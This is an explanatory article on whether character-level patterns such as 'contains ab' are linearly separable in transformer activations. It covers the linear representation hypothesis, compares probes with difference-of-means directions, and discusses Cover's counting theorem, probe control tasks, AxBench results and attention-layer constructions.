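# Linear separability of character-level patterns in transformer activations

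## What it means for a letter pattern to have a direction

A neural network that processes text turns each string it reads into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A character-level pattern is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides the vectors of strings that have the pattern from the vectors of strings that lack it. For example, the pattern "contains ab" has a direction in a model if a weighted sum of the numbers in a string's vector, with one fixed weight per number, shows whether the string contains "ab". The same weights must work for every string, including "cabcc" and "ccabb", which contain "ab", and "bacca", which does not.

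Interpretability researchers try to explain what networks compute internally, and they often assume that directions of this kind exist. Letter patterns provide an unusually clean way to test that assumption.

### From characters to vectors

The models discussed here are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens. In a character-level model, each character is a token, so "cabcc" is five tokens. In a large language model, a token is usually a word or a piece of a word, and a tokenizer replaces it with an identification number before the network processes it. For example, "cat" might become 1777 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*), which does not show how the word is spelled.

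The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, the token embedding, and adds information about the token's position. From there the layers revise the vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at position i and layer l as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l),

where a is the output of the attention sublayer and f the output of the feedforward sublayer. Attention brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, while the feedforward part works on one position at a time. Because each sublayer adds to what is already there, researchers speak of a residual stream, a running vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for this view. An activation is any vector the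 network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input.

At the last "c" of "cabcc", before any layer has run, the vector depends only on the letter c and the position five. The string "ccccc" produces the same vector there, so no probe can use it to distinguish the two strings. Only attention can move information about the "a" and the "b" to that position. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) reports a small check of this sort, using a classifier trained on the vector of a special marker token. Before the first layer, that vector is the same for every sentence, and the classifier scored 50%, which is chance. After even one layer, the vector holds information about the rest of the sentence. In models that process text from left to right, only the final position has access to the whole string, so it is the natural place to look for a property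 of the whole string.

For weights w and activation h, the weighted sum is the dot product w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. Adding a constant b and checking the sign gives a yes-or-no answer. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface of dimension d−1 in general. The vector w is perpendicular to this hyperplane. A linear probe is a classifier that learns w and b from labelled activations without changing the network.

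### The patterns

| Pattern | Example | A string that has it | A string that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter present | contains "a" | cabcc | ccbcc |
| First letter | begins with "c" | cabcc | abccc |
| Letter at position i | third letter is "b" | cabcc | cacbc |
| Substring | contains "ab" | cabcc | cacbc |
| Subsequence | "a" and later "b", gaps allowed | cacbc | cbcac |
| Count | exactly three "c"s | cabcc | cabbc |
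| Parity of a count | an odd number of "c"s | cabcc | cabbc |

A count is a number rather than a yes-or-no property, so a study can either train a probe to predict the number or group counts into classes, as in the table.

The strings "cabcc" and "cacbc" have the same letters in a different order, and only the first contains "ab". A vector that recorded only how many times each letter occurs would be identical for both, so no method could use it to tell whether a string contains "ab". Unlike letter presence, counts and parity, patterns based on substrings, subsequences or positions therefore require the network to store some information about order.

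### The linear representation hypothesis

People who expect letter patterns to have directions are probably relying on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues with popularising the phrase in machine learning. They counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

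In one formal version, from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a hidden state h is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. Whether this sum captures letter order depends on what counts as a concept. If the concepts are single letters, the sum is the same for "cabcc" and "cacbc". It can differ only if the network also has vectors for concepts like "b in third place" or "a directly before b". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) asks more generally whether networks hold structure beyond a "bag of features".

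Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form that all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form probably untrue. Counterexamples to the strong form include the circular arrangement of the days of the week that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A network that used "contains ab" without representing it as a direction would also count against the strong form, but not against the weak form, which doesn't require any particular pattern to have a direction.

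Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in use for the claim that a concept "is a direction". On the subspace reading, the differences between paired words ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") all lie along one line. On the measurement reading, a linear probe can recover the concept. On the intervention reading, adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

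Their proof linking these readings starts from the last step of a language model. The model maps a context x to a vector λ(x), has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is therefore λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If every such pair differs along one common direction, then the log-odds of the concept are a positive multiple of the dot product between λ(x) and that direction, which is what a linear probe computes. Intervention uses a companion direction in the space of contexts. Adding it to λ(x) raises the odds of the target concept without changing the odds of concepts that can vary independently. The two directions coincide only under a suitable inner product, which is generally not the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues estimated such an inner product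 from the covariance of the model's word vectors and tested their account on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

The same algebra settles one case for letter patterns. Suppose a transformer learns to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a string contains "ab". The log-odds of "yes" over "no" are the dot product of its last-layer activation with γ(yes) − γ(no). If the model prefers the right answer for every string, its last-layer activations must be linearly separable, so finding a direction there is expected. It remains open whether the pattern is linearly separable in earlier layers, or in models that weren't trained to answer the question.

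Another part of the framework applies poorly to letter patterns. Park and colleagues use an inner product that makes two concepts perpendicular if they are causally separable, meaning that every combination of their values is possible. Letter patterns overlap too much to meet this condition. For example, any string that contains "ab" also contains "b".

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis differently, into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that each feature's value can be recovered, to within a small error, by taking the dot product of the activation with some probe vector. They proved that linear accessibility requires more dimensions. With m features, of which at most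 k are active at once, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice if the decoder may be non-linear. A linear decoder needs on the order of k² dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, and k²·log m is enough.

This gives a rough estimate of the width needed for strings. The 26 letters form 676 two-letter substrings, and a string of n letters contains at most n−1 of them, so a width that grows with the square of the length is enough to read all of them linearly. The lower bound may not apply to strings, because neighbouring substrings share a letter and many combinations never occur. Even with enough width, training may not produce activations from which every substring can be read linearly.

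By late 2026 the debate had moved from whether the hypothesis is true to what counts as a test of it. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can always survive a counterexample, because a defender can reply that the feature was not one of the "some". They propose that every claim name the model, the layer and position, the feature, the set of inputs and the error it tolerates. An experiment they cite, on the board game Othello, shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes on a model trained on game records distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. Lee and colleagues also note that the proofs concern the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes further and treats the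 hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The model represents 'contains ab' linearly" can mean four things, each requiring different evidence: that a linear probe does better than guessing, that some hyperplane sorts every string correctly, that a hyperplane perpendicular to the difference between the class averages does so, or that the model's computation uses the direction.

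A linear probe can beat guessing at whether a string contains "ab" even if the activations carry no information about letter order, so its accuracy may not reflect anything about the substring itself. There are 243 five-letter strings over a, b and c, and 99 of them contain "ab", so always answering "no" is right 59% of the time. Suppose an activation encodes only which letters occur and how many "c"s there are. A linear rule that answers "yes" when both "a" and "b" occur and there is at most one "c" is right for 186 of the 243 strings, or 77%.

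Perfect separation requires a hyperplane with all the "ab" strings on one side and all the other strings on the other. This can be easy on a small sample, because a hyperplane in d dimensions can split any d+1 points in general position, however they are labelled. With 256-dimensional activations, a hyperplane could therefore separate all 243 strings even if they were labelled at random. In the language models tested in *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear classifier with few training examples reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* offers better evidence, since its training set was much larger than the number of dimensions. Its linear classifier was right on 100% of the training sentences and 95% of the baseline test set.

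The difference of means is the average activation of strings with the pattern minus the average of those without it. It can point the wrong way even when a separating hyperplane exists. Garg and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with vectors for "cat" and "happy". In a version for letters, a network adds (0.5, 0.87) when a string contains "a" and (1, 0) for every "c".

| String | Contains "a" | Activation | Score along the difference of means | Score with weights (0, 1.15) |
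|---|---|---|---|---|
| bbbb | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| bccc | no | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| abbb | yes | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 1 |
| accc | yes | (3.5, 0.87) | 2.5 | 1 |

Over these four strings, the difference of means is (0.5, 0.87), which is the vector the network adds for "a". But "bccc" scores higher along it than "abbb", so no threshold separates the classes. The weights (0, 1.15) do separate them, because they ignore the "c"s. Yao and colleagues explain that the difference of means should not be confused with a probe, because it is a displacement between points, while a probe measures those points. Stretching one coordinate of the space tenfold also stretches the displacement tenfold in that coordinate, but the matching probe weight must shrink tenfold to give the same reading.

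None of this shows that the model uses the direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, which probes can test, and using it to produce the output, which requires an intervention to test. For "cabcc", the intervention would be to change the activation along the direction and check whether the model then behaves as if the "ab" were missing. Separation and use may still be related in practice. Braun added difference-of-means vectors to the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors changed the model's behaviour more reliably on datasets where the two classes were further apart along the vector's direction. However, this is a correlation across datasets, and the behaviours were not letter patterns.

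### Why letters make a good test

Most work on linear directions concerns properties such as sentiment or truth, whose labels are open to dispute. Braun lists sentences that mislead anyone who reads them word by word, such as "Not too bad actually" as a reply to "How are you doing?". Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. Studies can also use the same name for different things. Lee and colleagues note that one study of gender used pairs like "king" and "queen" while another looked at bias in sentences about nurses. When a probe for such a property fails, the cause may be the model, the labels or the definition.

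The pattern "contains ab" is completely defined, so a one-line program can label any string without error. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input text alone, and a letter pattern fits that definition exactly. Researchers can enumerate every string up to some length and test separability on all of them, as its definition requires. A three-letter alphabet gives 6,561 strings of length eight, many more than the number of dimensions in a small network. Researchers can also hold the letter counts fixed and vary only the order, which removes the shortcut behind the 77% above.

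Researchers have also found directions for letter patterns in ordinary language models. Lee and colleagues cite work on Pythia-70M, a small open model, in which a sparse autoencoder found a direction for words that begin with "w" without being given labels. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Pythia reads tokens rather than letters, so this direction reflects something the model learned about spelling from text in which most of the spelling was hidden.

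## Finding a direction by probe or by difference of means, and checking the result

Researchers usually find a direction from labelled strings by training a linear probe, most often with logistic regression, or by taking the difference of means. The two methods can give very different directions on the same data.

### Formulas for the two directions

Suppose N strings have activations h₁, …, h_N, and each has a label y, which is 1 if the string contains "ab" and 0 if it doesn't. Logistic regression converts the weighted sum into a probability,

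p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and searches for the w and b that minimise the average loss

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is low when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities.

If the classes are linearly separable, this search never reaches a best w and b. Doubling w and b doesn't move the hyperplane but moves every probability closer to 0 or 1, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states that there is no finite best fit if and only if some hyperplane has no point on its wrong side. Researchers therefore add a penalty such as λ‖w‖², which grows with the size of the weights. The choice of λ can affect the direction they get.

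The difference of means needs no search. With μ₊ for the average activation of strings that have the pattern and μ₋ for the average of the rest, it is

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

To use it as a classifier, one can put the threshold halfway between the two averages, which means setting b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how language models represent true and false statements, call this kind of classifier a mass-mean probe. They also use a version that corrects for covariance. With a ridge term, the correction is

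w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how activations vary around their class average. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the coordinates that vary a lot among strings with the same label. The ridge term λI adds a small constant to the diagonal so that the matrix has an inverse.

Logistic regression is closely related to the difference of means. Suppose training starts with w = 0 and with b set so that p equals π, the share of strings that have the pattern. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is then −π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋), so the first training step goes exactly along the difference of means. Later steps usually turn away from that direction, but a very strong penalty keeps the probe close to it.

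### A four-point example

Suppose a network adds (1, 3) to the activation when a string has the pattern and subtracts (1, 3) when it doesn't. It also adds or subtracts (0, 5) depending on an unrelated feature. The four combinations give the activations (1, −2) and (1, 8) for strings with the pattern, and (−1, 2) and (−1, −8) for strings without it. The class averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the difference of means is (2, 6).

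| Activation | Has the pattern | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (2, 6) | Score with (2, 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | yes | 1 | 50 | 3.8 |
| (1, −2) | yes | 1 | −10 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 2) | no | −1 | 10 | −1.5 |
| (−1, −8) | no | −1 | −50 | −3.8 |

The direction (1, 0) separates all four points with a threshold of zero. The raw difference misclassifies two of them because it gives most of its weight to the second coordinate, where the unrelated feature causes large variation.

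The last column shows the corrected direction. Within each class the first coordinate doesn't vary and the second has a variance of 25, so Σ has no inverse and the ridge term is necessary. With λ = 1, the correction divides the first coordinate of (2, 6) by 1 and the second by 26, which gives (2, 0.23) and classifies every point correctly. Any ridge below 5 works here, while a larger one leaves the direction too close to the raw difference. The pseudo-inverse, a common substitute for the inverse, would fail because it sets the first coordinate, which has no variance, to zero, and only that coordinate separates the classes. The covariance of all four points together does have an inverse, and using it gives (2, 0) without a ridge.

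The raw difference is a poor classifier in this example, but it is the right direction for an edit. Subtracting (2, 6) from (1, 8) gives (−1, 2), the activation of a string that lacks the pattern, with the other feature unchanged. Subtracting (2, 0) instead gives (−1, 8), which no string produces. The distinction that Yao and colleagues draw between a displacement and a measurement therefore matters in practice.

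Marks and Tegmark describe the same situation for truth. If the direction of some other feature isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when the two features vary independently. They found that mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, but the mass-mean directions had more causal influence on the model's output. Some later work, such as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), runs several methods side by side: logistic regression, mass-mean probes, a small nonlinear network and a linear support vector machine, which picks the hyperplane with the widest margin between the classes. On the four points above, the direction (1, 0) gives the widest margin.

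The edit in the example works because the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes. Letter patterns rarely meet this condition. Among the 243 five-letter strings over a, b and c, those that contain "ab" have an average of 1.97 "a"s and 1.06 "c"s, while the rest have 1.46 and 2.08. If the network also encodes letter counts, a difference of means over all 243 strings will mix the direction for "ab" with directions for more "a"s, more "b"s and fewer "c"s. Researchers can avoid this by averaging over sets of strings with matching letter counts.

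### What the class means reveal about separability

If a hyperplane separates two classes, their means must differ. Suppose w·h + b is positive for every string with the pattern and negative for every string without it. Averaging over each class preserves the signs, so w·μ₊ + b > 0 > w·μ₋ + b. Subtracting gives w·(μ₊ − μ₋) > 0, which is impossible if the means are equal. It also follows that the angle between w and the difference of means is less than 90 degrees.

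Two classes can have different mean activations without being linearly separable. Suppose six strings contain 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 "c"s, and the activation holds only this count. For the pattern "exactly three c's", the mean is 3 for the one string that has it and 2.4 for the other five. No threshold separates the classes, because 3 lies between 2 and 4, the counts of two strings without the pattern.

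Different means do guarantee something weaker. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one if and only if the class means are equal. The result covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, including the logistic loss.

For one half of the proof, Jensen's inequality shows that replacing every activation with its class mean never raises a linear predictor's expected loss, provided the loss is convex. If the class means are equal, every string then has the same activation, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant. For the logistic loss, the other half follows from the gradient above, which is zero at the best constant predictor only if μ₊ = μ₋. Whenever the means differ, a small step along their difference therefore lowers the loss.

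A logistic probe minimizes a convex loss instead of maximizing accuracy, so it can miss a more accurate linear rule for a letter pattern. For example, an activation might hold only the number of "c"s in each of the 32 five-letter strings made of "a" and "c". The average is 2.5 both for strings with an odd number of "c"s and for strings with an even number, so a logistic probe for parity would settle on a constant answer, which is right for half the strings. Yet the linear rule "odd if there are at least three c's" is right for 22 of the 32, or 69%.

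*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) makes a similar point about AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When the two classes have equal means, a linear score can still have an AUC other than 0.5, which is chance. In the parity example, the number of "c"s has an AUC of 0.51. A fully fitted logistic probe, however, will have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on its own training data.

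The theorem also leads to a way of removing a pattern. Belrose and colleagues derived the linear edit that makes the class means equal with the smallest average squared change to the activations. On the four points above, it subtracts (1, 3) times the first coordinate from each activation, which turns (1, 8) and (−1, 2) into the same point, (0, 5). An experimenter could apply this edit to a model that detects "ab" and see whether the model's answers get worse.

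The edit generally blocks only linear probes, and only on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues found another limitation when they applied it to image models. In chest X-rays, the edit equalised the means over all patients, but the presence of a chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, after the edit, strings with and without "ab" might have equal mean activations over a whole dataset, but a linear probe could still distinguish them among strings with the same letter counts.

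### How often random labels are separable

A separating hyperplane is informative only if it was unlikely to exist by chance. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculated this probability by counting the ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit an equivalent counting result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

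Let C(N, d) be the number of ways to split N points in d dimensions with a hyperplane through the origin. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first N points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, d−1) labellings of this kind. Therefore

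C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

A single point has two labellings, and repeating the step gives

C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (N−1 choose k) for k from 0 to d−1].

A probe with a constant term b acts like a hyperplane through the origin in one more dimension, so d becomes d+1. Dividing the number of separable labellings by the 2^N possible labellings gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability of at most d heads in N−1 fair coin tosses. For d = 64 and N = 130, the probability of at most 64 heads in 129 tosses is exactly one half, by symmetry.

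| Randomly labelled points in 64 dimensions | Probability that a hyperplane separates them |
|---|---|
| 65 | 100% |
| 110 | about 97% |
| 130 | 50% |
| 150 | about 5% |
| 200 | less than one in a million |

For datasets of a few hundred strings, how much evidence perfect separation provides depends on the width of the network. With 64-dimensional activations, a random labelling of all 243 five-letter strings would almost never be separable, so separating "ab" perfectly would be evidence of structure. With 128 dimensions, about 83% of random labellings would be separable, so the same result would be very little evidence of structure.

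Cover also called a new point ambiguous if some of the separating hyperplanes put it in one class and others put it in the other. By his formula, after a separable random labelling of 130 points in 64 dimensions, a new point has an 86% probability of being ambiguous. A probe fitted to so few strings would still label the next string, but the training data wouldn't determine that label. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) mention a rule of thumb from linear regression to use at least about three times as many training examples as dimensions, or 192 strings for 64 dimensions.

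The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which here means that no d+1 of them lie on the same (d−1)-dimensional hyperplane. Reed and Marks warn that far fewer labellings may be separable when this assumption fails. Activations of short strings can be far from general position. If a network only adds up one vector for each letter in each position, the activations of five-letter strings over three letters vary in at most 10 dimensions, two per position, however wide the network is. Perfect separation in such a network would be much stronger evidence than one would expect from its width.

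### Checks on a probe

The most direct way to address overfitting is to test the probe on strings it didn't see in training. With few strings, the measured accuracy is imprecise. Holding out a fifth of 243 strings leaves 49 for testing, and an accuracy of 90% on 49 strings has a standard error of about four percentage points. Repeating the split several times or using longer strings helps. A random split puts similar strings, such as "cabcc" and "cabca", in both the training and test sets. A stricter test trains on strings with "ab" in some positions and tests on strings with "ab" in other positions. A probe that passes only the random split may have found patterns such as "ab in second place" rather than "contains ab".

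Refitting the probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can fit arbitrary labels on the actual activations, without assuming the activations are in general position. If the probe also reaches 100% training accuracy on shuffled labels, its training accuracy on the real labels isn't evidence that the activations encode the pattern. The probe trained on shuffled labels should score near chance on held-out strings.

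In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a more structured version of this check. They studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in ELMo, a language model that predates large transformers. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

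| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

An MLP probe, which has at least one hidden nonlinear layer, was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising random labels. A researcher judging by accuracy alone might have preferred the MLP probe. Shrinking its hidden layer removed much of its capacity to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular method of restraining such probes, didn't reliably help.

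*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects to control tasks because the best possible way to solve one is pure memorisation. It also points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the two tasks differ in more than the meaning of their labels.

The design needs some adaptation for whole strings. Memorising words helps on new sentences because words recur, but each string in an enumerated dataset occurs only once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a variant that is better suited to strings. It trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Success was more common at early positions, so a probe could score well from the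 position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For "contains ab", the equivalent is to shuffle labels among strings with the same letter counts. This preserves any relationship between the counts and the labels but removes any that depends on letter order. For the 243 five-letter strings, no rule that uses only the counts, linear or not, can beat the 77% that the earlier linear rule reached. A probe that scores higher over the full set must therefore use some information about order, or have memorised strings it was trained on.

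Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Random weights can preserve a lot of information about the input, and a wide layer can make some of it linearly readable. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech was 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words. The accuracy gap was larger for grammatical links between words, with 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% and 84.5% on the trained layers. If a direction for a letter pattern is equally clear in an untrained transformer, it is little evidence of what the model learned in training.

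MLP probes still help explain why a linear probe fails. If an MLP probe detects "ab" on held-out strings and a linear probe can't, the activations contain the information but not along a single direction. If both fail, the information may be missing, or the MLP may have had too little data. Hewitt and Liang found a similar gap for the grammatical links, where an MLP reached 92.3% and the simpler bilinear probe 89.0%. But the MLP was slightly better still at the control task, so its advantage may have come from memorisation.

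Accuracy is also misleading when the pattern is rare. About 0.6% of random five-letter strings over the full alphabet contain "ab", so a probe that always answers "no" is 99.4% accurate. Its AUC is 0.5, because it scores all strings equally. Another common measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds). Adding more strings without the pattern leaves the AUC roughly unchanged if they resemble the earlier ones, but it lowers F1 because the number of false positives grows.

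### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models towards them, includes a large comparison of the two kinds of direction. It covers two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are short descriptions in ordinary language rather than letter patterns. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive. The probe and the difference of means were fitted to the vectors of individual tokens, so they had many more data points than texts.

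The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.942 and 0.940. Sparse autoencoders, which were trained without labels, scored 0.695. The first two methods stayed fairly close when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples per concept, so that only about 1% of examples were positive. Average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for the difference of means and from 0.91 to 0.69 for the probe.

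These detection scores are less impressive given that a classifier using word counts, without using the model's activations, reached an AUC of 0.914. One reason for its score may be that GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples while the Gemma models wrote the ordinary negative ones, so the two classes could differ in style as well as in the concept. Word counts are a shortcut here, as letter counts are for "ab".

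The two directions performed differently in steering. Wu and colleagues scaled all directions to the same length, then added a multiple of each to the activations while the model answered a request, tuning the multiple for each concept. A language model rated each answer on the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, each from 0 to 2. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

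| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means steered more than twice as well as the probe, although the two were equally good at detection. A possible explanation, illustrated by the four-point example, is that a probe's weights can detect a feature accurately without pointing in the direction the activation moves when the feature changes. The benchmark didn't test this explanation. Even the difference of means scored only about a quarter as high on steering as asking for the concept in the prompt. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. It matched the other two methods in detection and more than doubled the steering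 score of the difference of means.

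## Which string patterns an attention layer can make separable

A probe or a difference of means can find a direction only if the network's layers have created it. For a simple attention layer, one can work out by hand which letter patterns get a direction.

### Averaging the letters

An attention layer computes weighted averages. Each position j supplies a value vector v_j, which holds the information it passes on, and a key vector k_j. The position that receives the average supplies a query vector q. Leaving out a scaling constant, it receives

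α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_n v_n, where α_j = exp(q·k_j) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ).

If all queries and keys are zero, every weight α_j equals 1/n, and attention is uniform. Suppose also that the letters have the one-hot vectors a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The last position then receives each letter's share of the string, which for "cabcc" is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction to prove that a one-layer transformer can count a symbol's occurrences exactly if its width is at least the number of symbols.

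Trained networks don't use one-hot vectors, but the same patterns are separable if the letter vectors are linearly independent, because an invertible linear map then turns the average back into letter shares. A network with fewer dimensions than letters may not be able to separate some of them. For example, if the vectors have one dimension, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2, "contains a" is separable for strings of up to four letters but not five, because "abbbb" and "ccccc" both average 0.2. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count, accuracy dropped once the number of symbols exceeded the width. Most character-level models are wide enough for 26 letters.

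The letter shares make "contains a" separable, because the share of "a" in a string of length n is either 0 or at least 1/n. A threshold of 1/(2n) therefore works for strings of up to n letters. The gap shrinks as strings get longer, so no single positive threshold works for every length. Michael Hahn proved more generally in 2020 that changing one symbol changes a transformer's output by at most an amount on the order of 1/n. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) discusses this result and shows that layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a fixed variance, can remove the dependence on length. It does so fully only without the small constant that standard implementations add to the variance.

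The difference of means can find the right direction for "contains a" and still give wrong answers. Of the 59,049 strings of length ten over the letters "a", "b" and "c", 98.3% contain an "a". If the letters are equally likely, the mean a-share is 0.339 for these strings and 0 for the rest. Since "b" and "c" are interchangeable, the difference of means is (0.339, −0.170, −0.170), and the score along it depends only on the a-share. Every string with an "a" therefore scores higher than every string without one, so the AUC is 1. This separation isn't due to spare dimensions, because the strings produce 66 different vectors of letter shares, all in one plane, and by Cover's theorem a line would almost never separate that many randomly labelled points.

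But the threshold halfway between the class means is an a-share of 0.17. Strings with exactly one "a" have a share of 0.1, so they are misclassified. They make up about 9% of the strings that contain an "a". Overall accuracy is 91.3%, which is worse than always answering "yes". Correcting for covariance doesn't help, because the corrected score also depends only on the a-share and has the same halfway point. Any threshold between 0 and 0.1 would classify every string correctly.

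### Why "ab" needs a step before the average

Letter shares contain no information about order, and adding more uniform layers doesn't change this by itself. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that have no position information and let every position attend to the whole string. With uniform layers, these transformers recognise only counting properties, which are patterns that stay the same however the letters are reordered. This class is still large and includes every combination of polynomial inequalities in the letter counts. Models that process text from left to right can pick up some order even without position information, because earlier positions average over fewer letters.

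To detect "ab", a network has to combine information about neighbouring letters. It can start by copying the previous letter to each position, using an attention head whose weights depend only on position. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) gave their model's first layer position-based heads that can do this. After the copying, each position holds its own letter and the one before it. Averaging these vectors across positions still doesn't make "contains ab" linearly separable.

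| Average over the five positions | cabcc | cacbc |
|---|---|---|
| Current letter is a, b, c | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| Previous letter is a, b, c | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Previous letter is a and current letter is b | 0.2 | 0 |

The first two rows are identical for the two strings, so no classifier could use these averages to tell the strings apart. The previous letters of a string are all its letters except the last, so averaging them adds no information about which letters are neighbours. A residual connection would also keep the last position's own vector, which encodes the last two letters. This vector distinguishes "cabcc" from "cacbc", but not "cabccc" from "cacbcc".

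The third row needs a nonlinear step. A feedforward unit can compute it with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

u = ReLU([previous letter is a] + [current letter is b] − 1).

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so u is 1 only where both statements are true. Averaging u gives 1/5 for "cabcc" and 0 for "cacbc". For any string of length n, the average is the number of "ab"s divided by n, so "contains ab" is separable with the same 1/n gap as "contains a". The unit must come before the average, because if it came after, it would compute ReLU(0.2 + 0.2 − 1), which is 0 for both strings.

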